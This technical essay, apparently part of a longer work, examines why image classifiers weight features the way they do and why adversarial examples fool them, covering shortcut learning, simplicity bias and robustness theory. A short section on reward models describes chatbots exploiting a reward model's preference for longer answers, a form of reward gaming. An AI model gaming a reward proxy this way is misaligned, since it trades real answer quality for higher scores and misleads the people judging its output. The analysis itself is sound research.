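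The formula doesn't depend on whether people can see the feature or have a word for it. Training lowers a loss that depends only on the pictures, the labels and the network's outputs, so nothing in the loss favours a tail over an equally useful pattern of faint pixels. Ilyas and colleagues also showed by experiment that such patterns exist and predict labels well. They conclude that the trouble with adversarial examples is "human-centric", because it arises from a human idea of which features should count.

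People who use a classifier want the human concept. Someone who asks for a tench detector wants to find the fish, and a detector that responds to fingers will miss a tench in a pond and may wrongly report one in a photograph of a gardener. Fingers and fish are equally good features only as long as they appear together. Brendel and Bethge similarly expect a network that recognizes cats by their fur and eyes to fail on cartoons, which lack the local detail of photographs.

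This reply applies a different standard from Ilyas and colleagues, whose claim is about what training rewards, so it doesn't contradict them. It also assumes that because people supplied the labels, the labels somehow contain the human concept and the network can find it there.

### Several rules for the same labels

A number puzzle by Yudkowsky shows why the labels may not be enough. It appears in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a wiki page about teaching concepts to an AI system. Someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The page lists four rules that fit:

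| Rule | 3, 5, 13, 19 | 4, 14, 28 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | yes | no | no | no | no |

All four rules fit every labelled example, but they differ on 7, 9 and 21. The examples don't determine which rule the person meant, so a learner that picks one must be using something else, such as a preference for simple rules.

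Photographs of pandas leave the same kind of gap. The rules "has a panda's shape", "has a panda's fur" and "has both" all give the right answer for an ordinary photograph, but they give different answers for an animal with a panda's shape and a gibbon's fur. A million more ordinary photographs wouldn't help, because shape and fur match in those too. Photographs that separate the two would help, such as one of a panda in silhouette at dusk, labelled "panda", which the rule about fur gets wrong.

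Finding enough cases where the rules differ is hard, because someone has to think of each way they could differ. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that learns to make burritos. Even if people show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum and label it bad, the machine may still accept one poisoned with ricin.

Yudkowsky suggests looking for a rule that is simple but also conservative, meaning it accepts as few things as possible. For pandas, that would favour the rule that requires both shape and fur, which is roughly how Booth and Waxman's three-year-olds treated animals. Under this rule, a panda-shaped animal with gibbon fur is neither a panda nor, by the same reasoning, a gibbon. An ImageNet classifier can't give that answer, because its 1,000 probabilities must add up to 1 and none of its categories is "something else".

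### What the premise needs

The first premise can be true or false only if it specifies a set of pictures, a list of categories and a kind of shape. One could then test it by training one network on silhouettes and another on small patches, and comparing them on the same animals. The BagNet experiment covers the patch half of this test for ImageNet. If pandas and gibbons were the only categories, the silhouette network would probably do well. But the patch network might do just as well, since a patch 33 pixels wide can be large enough to show a panda's eye and the black fur around it.

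Whether shape is more diagnostic also depends on what it is compared with. A panda's whole outline is surely a better guide than one scrap of its fur. It is much less clear that outlines would be a better guide than all the patches in a picture together, which were enough for 87.6% accuracy across 1,000 categories.

The evidence that shape is more diagnostic is strongest for human practice and for changing conditions in the world. But the panda argument needs shape to be more diagnostic in the training set, because its second premise is about how training weights features, and training uses only those photographs. Human practice explains why "panda" is still the right answer for the altered picture, but it gives no reason to expect that a network trained on ImageNet would have found shape the best way to reach that answer.

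## Whether training gives more weight to more diagnostic features

The second premise of the panda argument can be proved mathematically if features are independent pieces of evidence and training reaches the lowest possible loss. Each feature's weight then depends only on how diagnostic it is, and more diagnostic features always get more weight. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, and in some experiments it has given more weight to less diagnostic features.

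### The ideal weights

Suppose a model has a single shape detector that outputs +1 for a panda's shape and −1 for a gibbon's. The detector is right with probability a for both animals, and half the photographs show pandas. The model multiplies the detector's output by a weight w to get a score s, then converts s into a probability of "panda" with the two-category version of softmax, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of zero gives 50%, and a large positive score gives nearly 100%.

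When the detector is right, the correct label gets probability σ(w). When it is wrong, the correct label gets 1 − σ(w). The average loss is therefore

L(w) = −a ln σ(w) − (1 − a) ln(1 − σ(w))

The slope of L as w increases is σ(w) − a. So raising the weight lowers the loss as long as the model's confidence is below the detector's accuracy, and raises it after that. The minimum is where the two are equal, which gives

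w = ln(a / (1 − a))

This is the detector's log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely an observation is under one class than the other. Here a panda produces a reading of +1 with probability a, and a gibbon does so with probability 1 − a.

If a texture detector is added, and its errors are independent of the shape detector's among pandas and among gibbons, then the probability of any pair of readings for each animal is the product of the two separate probabilities. The two log-likelihood ratios therefore add. Their sum converts to the exact proportion of pandas among photographs with those readings, and predicting that proportion gives the lowest possible average loss. Each detector's ideal weight is therefore the same as it would be alone.

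Suppose the shape detector is right 95% of the time and the texture detector 70%. Their weights are ln 19 = 2.94 and ln(7/3) = 0.85.

| Shape reading | Texture reading | Score | Probability of "panda" |
|---|---|---|---|
| panda | panda | 3.79 | 98% |
| panda | gibbon | 2.10 | 89% |
| gibbon | panda | −2.10 | 11% |
| gibbon | gibbon | −3.79 | 2% |

When the shape and texture detectors disagree, the ideal model assigns 89% probability to the animal that the shape reading indicates. Counting animals gives the same figure. Out of 1,000 pandas and 1,000 gibbons, 285 pandas and 35 gibbons have a panda-like shape reading and a gibbon-like texture reading, so 285 of the 320 animals with those readings, or 89%, are pandas.

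In its strongest form, the second premise is that a feature's weight depends only on its reliability. Shape then outweighs texture in this conflict, but texture keeps some influence because the ideal model ignores a feature only if it is no better than chance.

The exact weights depend on the loss. *Predicting with High Correlation Features* (Arpit, Xiong and Socher, 2019) derives them for a linear model trained to minimise squared error, and finds that they also depend on how reliably each feature matches the label. For the two detectors here, squared error gives weights of about 0.87 and 0.09. The more reliable feature still gets more weight, but the ratio is about ten to one instead of 3.5 to one.

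### When features are correlated

Features in photographs are rarely independent. Poor light, for example, can make both shape and texture readings less reliable. If one detector is an exact copy of another, their two weights must add up to the ideal weight for one detector, as with the matching texture features in the earlier panda model.

Because of this, the premise can be false for individual features. Suppose the model has two identical shape detectors that split the weight of 2.94 equally, so each gets 1.47. A single texture detector that is right 85% of the time gets 1.73, more than either shape detector, although it is less diagnostic. The premise still holds if the two shape detectors are counted as one feature.

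Partial correlation has stranger effects. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses artificial data with two features, called the core and the shortcut. Each feature's values form a bell curve, centred above zero for one class and below zero for the other. The paper finds the ideal weights with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method that sets them in proportion to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ lists how far each curve's centre is from zero and Σ records how much the values vary, separately and together.

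In their experiments, the core feature alone was right 90% of the time, and the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The formula then gives these weights:

| Accuracy of shortcut alone | Shortcut's weight if independent | Shortcut's weight at correlation 0.6 | Core's weight at correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.07 | 0.84 | 2.06 |
| 78% | 1.54 | 0.01 | 2.56 |
| 70% | 1.05 | −0.76 | 3.02 |

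A shortcut that is right 78% of the time adds almost nothing here to what the core feature already provides. If it is right only 70% of the time, its weight is negative, so a panda-like reading counts towards "gibbon". The shortcut then acts as a suppressor, like the lighting measurement described earlier, and mainly corrects errors that it shares with the core feature.

### Why real training can miss the ideal

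The ideal weights are the ones with the lowest possible loss. Training starts from other weights, changes them in small steps and eventually stops, so the final weights depend on the path training takes as well as on which weights have the lowest loss.

If a feature is always right, its log-likelihood ratio is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the feature's weight grows. When several features are perfect on the training photographs, very different rankings of them can all bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and the training procedure determines which ranking the network learns. For linear models, as Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

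The width of a gap depends on the scale of the features. Suppose shape readings are ±1 and texture readings are ±10, and both are always right. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the feature's value, so if both weights start at zero, every step raises the texture weight ten times as much as the shape weight. Texture readings are also ten times as large, so texture contributes 100 times as much to the score. If the two features conflicted, texture would therefore determine the classification, even though both are equally diagnostic.

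Learning one feature also slows the learning of others. The gradient is proportional to the gap between the model's probability and the correct answer. This gap is 0.5 when the score is zero, but only 0.007 once an easy feature has raised the score to 5, so the gradient for learning anything else from that photograph is about 75 times smaller. A feature that the network learns late may therefore never get the weight it would have had if the network had learned it first.

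Finally, a deep network has to learn its features before it can weight them. A few filters may be enough to detect a repeated pattern, but detecting an outline may take many layers. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues use "availability" to mean how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label. The ideal weights don't depend on availability.

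### Easy features against reliable ones

Researchers test how much availability matters by building datasets in which they can vary it separately from diagnosticity. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 held an easy feature, which a single layer could extract. The other 16 held a hard feature based on an exclusive-or, a rule that no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. They kept the hard feature matching the label 90% of the time and varied how often the easy one matched it, from 50% to 100%.

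The experiment measured reliance on each feature by testing the network on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. The network relied mostly on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it had switched to the easy one by the time that feature was 80% accurate. The ideal weights at that point would be 2.20 for the hard feature and 1.39 for the easy one, so the network clearly reversed their order of importance. However, it had only 256 training examples and might have learned the hard feature better with more.

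Hermann and Lampinen also made pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these properties each predicted the label perfectly. After training, one property was always much easier to decode from the network's activity than the other. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights.

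Shape isn't always the less available feature. Which feature is easier to extract depends on the pictures, and the textures here were finer and more varied than a plain block of colour. The features a trained network would favour could be predicted well from an untrained one, which suggests that part of the ranking comes from the network's design.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied availability more finely by multiplying the shortcut feature by a constant before mixing it into a list of 100 numbers. They trained networks on 3,200 examples, then tested them on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They gave each network a bias score from −1 to +1 by comparing its reliance on the shortcut with the ideal classifier's. A network that matched the ideal scored zero.

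When each feature was right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less diagnostic. One setting that produced a bias had a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear models had little bias, probably because neither feature was always right, so the loss had a definite minimum, which a linear model could reach by giving the amplified feature a smaller weight.

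They also derived a formula for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is now the amplification and μ, as before, is the distance of the feature's average reading from zero. For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so amplifying the weaker feature by a little over 24% is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The derivation uses several approximations. It also defines sensitivity through successive derivatives, and the two features first differ at the ninth, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

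One way to amplify a feature in a picture is to make it larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label, and an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. They then used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive of the label, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Removing patches of the background, or its colour, restored some of the accuracy.

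Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether size could explain a network's preferences between shape, texture and colour. They drew ten features, such as a triangle, a banded pattern and a red circle, and trained ResNet-18 on classes that each combined two of them. They then showed the network new combinations of features from different classes and counted how often each feature determined the answer.

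A feature won more often the more pixels it covered. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences swapped too. With size controlled, the network had no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Features won less often when their appearance varied within a class, overlapped with another class's feature or was missing from some training pictures. These three results fit the second premise, since each change makes a feature less diagnostic. The effect of size doesn't, because a small triangle identified its class as reliably as a large one.

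This matters for fur because fur covers most of an animal's body, while the outline is only a thin line around it. But the drawings had black backgrounds and only a few simple features, so we can't tell from them how strong the effect is in ImageNet.

The balance also depends on the network's design. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, hid features in strings of bits, where the label depended on whether an unknown subset of the bits had an odd or even sum. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors made it less diagnostic. Transformers coped better with errors but struggled to learn features from long strings, even when those features were very reliable. Plain fully connected networks had the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the difference may not be due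 to design alone.

### How the amount of data changes the ranking

More data should favour the more diagnostic feature, according to Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the information needed to correct the rule's errors. If L is the length of the rule, N the number of examples and D the average cost of errors per example, the total is

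cost = L + N × D

L stays the same however many photographs there are, but the number of bits needed to correct errors grows with the data. Suppose a learner has to choose between the two detectors from the start of this section. Correcting the shape detector's errors takes 0.29 bits per photograph, and correcting the texture detector's takes 0.88. If the rule for shape is 6,000 bits longer, the texture detector gives the shorter description for up to about 10,000 photographs, and the shape detector does after that. With ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, the shape detector would save over 700,000 bits on errors, far more than the 6,000 its longer rule adds.

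Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified handwritten digits as above or below 5. The digit's shape determined the label, its colour was an easier but less reliable clue, and a small watermark at the edge gave further information but was complicated to learn. They report that as the amount of data increased, the networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts.

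If networks really behave like ideal compressors, this means the second premise holds for large datasets. But they still might not learn the features people want. The theory predicts that, with enough data, a network will also learn the watermarks, because they help on the training set, and will then fail on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks.

Outside artificial data, availability and diagnosticity are hard to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut feature increased as the feature predicted the label better. A high availability score for texture in real photographs might therefore partly reflect how diagnostic texture is. The measure also missed a shortcut that the network learned late in training.

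### Simplicity bias

Shah and colleagues found much more extreme cases, where networks completely ignored reliable features. They call a feature simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. A simple linear feature might be low for one class and high for the other, so one cut separates them. In a five-slab feature, the classes alternate in five blocks along a line, so separating them takes four cuts.

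Most of their artificial datasets had 50 features, one of them simpler than the other 49. To find out what a network used, they shuffled either the simple feature or all the complex ones and measured the effect on its answers. They also made pictures with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class had a 0 above a car, and the other had a 1 above a truck.

| Simplest feature | Other features | What trained networks used |
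|---|---|---|
| Linear, 100% accurate | Five-slab, each 100% accurate | Only the linear feature |
| Five-slab, 100% accurate | Seven-slab, each 100% accurate | Only the five-slab feature |
| Linear, 95% accurate | Seven-slab, each 100% accurate | Only the linear feature |
| Digit, 0 or 1 | Photograph, car or truck | Only the digit |

The third row is the most serious problem for the second premise. An ideal learner would ignore the simple 95% feature, because each of the complex features predicts the label perfectly. The networks ignored the complex features instead, and got 94% to 95% of the test examples right. Shah and colleagues confirmed that the same networks could learn the complex features by removing the simple one and training again, which gave 100% accuracy. Searching over learning rates and other training settings didn't fix the problem.

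Accuracy on the training examples was higher, at 98% to 99.9%. The linear feature was right only about 95% of the time, so the networks must have individually fitted many of the examples it got wrong, in ways that didn't carry over to new examples. Learning one of the perfect features would have removed the errors on both training and new examples, but the networks lowered the training loss without doing so.

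Shah and colleagues trained four networks on the digit-and-photograph pictures, including GoogLeNet, the network in the panda demonstration. GoogLeNet distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs, but when given both the digit and the photograph, it relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs had no effect.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The data had one linear feature and one three-slab feature, each of which predicted the label perfectly, and the rest was noise. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature were larger than those on the three-slab feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The three-slab weights had barely moved from their random starting values.

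It is less clear how far this applies to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence came from partly artificial datasets, because nobody has a general definition of a feature. A five-slab feature is also an odd model of an animal's outline, and panda photographs have no equivalent of a printed digit that always indicates the correct class.

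The effect weakens considerably when the training set includes a few examples in which the simple feature doesn't match the label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the digit experiment with the simple half matching the label 100%, 99% or 95% of the time. At 100%, the network followed the simple half and got every conflicting picture in the worst-affected group wrong. At 99% and 95%, it learned the complex half well, even if it didn't always use it.

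*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also found exceptions in the original task. It breaks a network's weights into components of different strengths and treats the strongest as the network's most important features. With this approach, it found networks that used the photograph half. Standard training on this task therefore often, but not inevitably, produces networks that completely ignore the harder feature.

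### Features that networks learn but underuse

A network that classifies pictures by their background may still have learned to recognize the bird. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on different versions of the Waterbirds dataset, then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives accuracy for the worst-affected group, such as water birds on land.

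| How often background matched bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognized birds almost equally well once the background was removed. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background had learned the bird features it needed, but a misleading background outweighed them. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's final scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. The ideal model uses the same kind of weighted sum, but with less weight on the background.

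If the weights are the problem, changing them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues kept every layer except the last and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been useful for typical pictures. On a task of judging hair colour from photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

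Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and people, so some of their good features may have come from that. The networks in the digit experiments had no such pretraining, yet a new last layer could still usually recover the harder feature. It failed when the simple half of the image always matched the label and the harder half showed a car or truck.

Retraining the last layer worked less well for shape and texture. Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on images whose shape and texture indicate different categories. The shape-bias score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 21.4%. Retraining its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet whose textures no longer indicate the category, raised the score to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%.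 So the last layer explains part of the preference for texture, but most of the difference between 21.4% and 81.4% required different features in the earlier layers.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data, with similarly mixed results. It could improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained networks were still susceptible to misleading correlations.

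Decoding shape from a network's internal activations gives another estimate of how much shape information goes unused. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed ImageNet-trained networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They trained probes to identify the shape and the texture from the last convolutional layer. Each property had 16 possible categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

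| Network | Shape decoded | Texture decoded | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 65.6% | 19.3% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture, yet the network classified images by texture more often. Shape became harder to decode in the layers after the last convolution, so those layers seem to discard some of it. But the gap between decoding and classification exaggerates how much the network underuses shape, because the researchers trained the decoding probes on labelled images whose shape and texture conflicted, while the network learned only from ordinary photographs, in which shape and texture indicated the same class.

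Islam, Kowal and colleagues (*Shape or Texture*, 2021) tested whether a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had learned the outlines of objects. They kept its weights fixed and trained three small layers on top to mark which pixels belonged to the object. The overlap with the correct outline was 79.8%, compared with 82.2% when they trained the entire network for the task and 58.0% when ResNet-50 had random weights. ResNet-50 had therefore learned nearly everything this task needed without being trained to find outlines.

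They also estimated how many of the 2,048 units in its last stage responded to each property. For shape, they compared a unit's activity on two versions of a photograph with different textures. For texture, they compared its activity on different photographs with the same texture applied. They estimated that 349 units responded to shape and 692 to texture. For a network trained on Stylized ImageNet, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture, so training had shifted the balance toward shape.

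These counts are rough, because the same method assigned 284 shape units to a BagNet with 33-pixel patches. That network can't detect an animal's whole outline, so "shape" must include local shape or some error in the method. In the outline test, the overlap for the ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 45.7% on images with altered textures, so the network's information about outlines partly depended on familiar textures.

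### Longer answers and reward models

The same problem arises in reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's answers. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. As *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains, reward models usually follow a 1952 formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that people prefer the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. With log loss, this is the same calculation as for pandas and gibbons, applied to the difference between two answers.

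Length is very easy for a reward model to extract, and it is somewhat diagnostic of which answer people prefer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that preferred answers tend to be longer. If people chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs and nothing else were known, the ideal weight on "longer" would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that could judge quality perfectly might need no weight on length. But quality is much harder to extract, so a reward model may use length as a substitute. Training a chatbot against that reward model then greatly amplifies a slight tendency in the data.

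*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models rate answers to medical questions, a task related to a trained reward model's but not the same. It compared the ratings each judge gave to different answers to the same question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. In simulated medical conversations, the improvement in rank was between 1.66 and 3.00 places.

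Longer medical answers may also be more complete, so these figures don't distinguish a preference for length from a preference for content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a cleaner test for reward models, in which a language model pads correct answers to school mathematics problems to an average of 477 words. The padded answers are still correct, so a reward model that scores one below a wrong answer must be responding to something other than correctness.

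Removing the influence of length has a drawback, as removing the influence of backgrounds did in Waterbirds. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work that tried two methods, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both made the scores depend less on length but made the reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

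## How many weak features outvote one strong feature

The third premise of the panda argument is that the feature with more weight prevails. This can fail even when a model weights every feature correctly, because several weaker features can together outweigh a stronger one.

This example combines the shape detector from the last section, which is right 95% of the time, with several texture detectors that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the ideal weights are still 2.94 for shape and 0.85 for each texture detector. The table shows what happens when shape indicates a panda and all the texture detectors indicate a gibbon.

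| Opposing texture detectors | Score | Probability of "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 4 | −0.44 | 39% |
| 5 | −1.29 | 22% |

Shape has more than three times the weight of any texture detector, but four texture detectors together outweigh it. "Gibbon" is then the better answer, because among 10,000 pandas and 10,000 gibbons, about 77 pandas and 120 gibbons would have this combination of readings.

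A small majority of the texture detectors can outweigh a shape that supports "panda". Each texture detector that supports "panda" cancels one that supports "gibbon", so with 100 of them, a split of 52 to 48 for "gibbon" is enough to make "gibbon" more likely.

These figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent. If the four texture detectors were copies of one program measuring the same patch of fur, they would all be right or wrong together. Four readings of "gibbon" would then contain no more information than one, and the probability of "panda" should be 89% rather than 39%. Adding the copies' individual ideal weights would count the same evidence four times, so the copies have to share the weight of a single detector.

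### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) took the same idea much further. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at η for one class and −η for the other. Once the class is fixed, all the features are independent.

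Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The two bell curves for a weak feature then overlap almost completely, and the sign of one weak feature gives the correct class 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 varies much less. Its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so its centre is three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

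The ideal classifier adds the log-likelihood ratios of all the features. A weak feature with value x has a log-likelihood ratio of 2ηx, or 0.06x here, which averages only 0.0018 in favour of the correct class. Over 10,000 weak features, this adds up to an average of 18, with a standard deviation of 6. The strong feature contributes 2.94 when it is right and −2.94 when it is wrong. This is far more than any single weak feature contributes, but when the strong feature and the weak features' total favour different classes, the total nearly always determines the classification. The ideal classifier is right about 99.95% of the time.

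Independence matters even more here than with four detectors. If the random variation in every pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01, the 10,000 features would be equivalent to only about 99 independent ones. Their average would be right 62% of the time and would contribute about 0.18 to the score, so the strong feature would decide almost every case and the third premise would be nearly true. How far that premise fails in a real network therefore depends on how many nearly independent weak features the network has found, a number that can't be worked out from the model.

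### Reversing the weak features

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. The attacker moves each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, so its bell curve is centred at −0.03 instead of 0.03, or the reverse. The shift is hard to notice in any single feature because it is only 6% of the feature's normal variation, but it moves the average of the weak features by six of that average's standard deviations.

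The pool now contributes −18 on average instead of 18. The attacker can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign still matches the label 95% of the time. But the pool outweighs the strong feature in the ideal classifier, whose accuracy falls from 99.95% to about 0.6%.

Tsipras and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a very small change to the input can make it predict the wrong label.

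Their first theorem applies to every possible classifier for this data, including nonlinear ones. If a classifier's accuracy on unaltered data is at least 1 − δ, and an attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, then its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, this bound is 19δ. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time on unaltered data, at most 76%.

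The figure of 19 can be derived from an example with 1,000 pandas and 1,000 gibbons, where shape is the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. After the attack, 950 of the pandas have a panda's shape and weak features that look exactly like a gibbon's. Among unaltered animals, 50 gibbons have the same combination, because their shape reading is wrong. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so a classifier that labels the 950 attacked pandas correctly must mislabel the 50 unaltered gibbons. Each error accepted on unaltered animals therefore gains at most 950/50 = 19 correct answers under attack. A classifier that uses only shape accepts all 50 of these errors and is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

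Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on the data, gets the wrong answer after such a small change. It uses the weak features because they are good evidence in unaltered data, where an animal with a panda's shape and 10,000 gibbon-like weak features usually is a gibbon. More training data wouldn't help, since the Bayes-optimal classifier is already based on complete knowledge of the data. The error occurs only because the attacker has given a panda a combination of features that usually belongs to a gibbon in ordinary data.

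The second theorem is about training a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss penalises examples on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Tsipras and colleagues assume p is at most 0.975 and η is at least 4/√d. With 10,000 weak features, η must be at least 0.04, so the example above falls just short. Under these conditions, a classifier with unit-length weights that minimises average loss is right more than 99% of the time on unaltered data, but less than 1% of the time when an attacker can change each feature by 2η.

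If training instead minimises the loss under attack, it gives the weak features zero weight. The classifier then uses only the strong feature, and its accuracy is p both on unaltered data and against any change smaller than 1.

### Many small changes to a weighted sum

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the paper with the panda, had already made a related argument in 2014 that doesn't depend on what the features predict. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average size of a weight is m. The fast gradient sign method moves every input by ε in the direction that does the most damage, which changes the score by

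ε · m · n

The limit on each change stays the same as the number of inputs grows, but the total effect on the score increases. In the example above, the ideal weight on each of the 10,000 weak features is 0.06, and the attacker moves each feature by 0.06. Together these changes shift the score by 36, enough to take it from 18 to −18.

If GoogLeNet's scores were simple weighted sums of its 150,528 inputs, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, changing every input by 0.007 would move a score by about 10.5. That would be enough to turn near certainty of one answer into near certainty of another.

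Random changes of the same size have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. If the attacker moved each of the 10,000 weak features up or down by 0.06 at random, the score would typically change by 0.36 instead of 36. This fits the earlier finding that the pattern of a change matters far more than its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a weighted sum, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of ordinary digits wrong, but 99% when they changed every pixel by .25 in whichever direction made an error more likely. People can still read the changed digits. Deep networks aren't weighted sums of their inputs, but many of their parts are designed to be close to linear because this makes them easier to train. When the researchers gradually increased ε for one digit, a network's scores changed in nearly straight lines.

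The argument explains why a model with many small weights is easy to fool, but not why it has those weights. One reason, according to Tsipras and colleagues, is that the weights make the model more accurate on ordinary data. Another is that some useless pixels in a finite training set will correlate slightly with the label by chance, and training will give them some weight too.

Even untrained networks can have this weakness. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves that one small gradient step will usually flip the answer of a convolutional network with random weights. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth nonlinear units, so it doesn't apply to GoogLeNet, whose ReLU units aren't smooth. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit weak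 but predictive features from those that don't. The panda demonstration alone doesn't show which kind of example it used.

### How adversarial training changes the weights

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network harder to fool. At each step, the training program looks for the change to each picture, within a fixed limit, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. It looks for new changes at the next step because the change that raises the loss most depends on the current weights.

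In a model that adds up weighted features, the attacker's worst change lowers the score for the correct answer by ε times the total size of the weights, or ε per unit of weight. Without an attack, each unit of weight on a feature raises that score by the feature's average agreement with the label, E[y · x]. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that, roughly, a feature is worth using only if this agreement is at least ε. In the example above, ε is 0.06. The strong feature's average agreement is 0.9, but each weak feature's is only 0.03. Pooling the weak features doesn't help, because the attacker can change all of them at once.

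Adversarial training therefore gives more weight to features that still indicate the correct class after the worst allowed change to the input, whereas ordinary training gives some weight to any feature that adds evidence, however weak.

Tsipras and colleagues saw this in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that were almost uncorrelated with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the training digits from 98.4% to 94.1% but raised accuracy under attack from less than 15% to 76.1%. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier that resisted attacks even better than the adversarially trained one.

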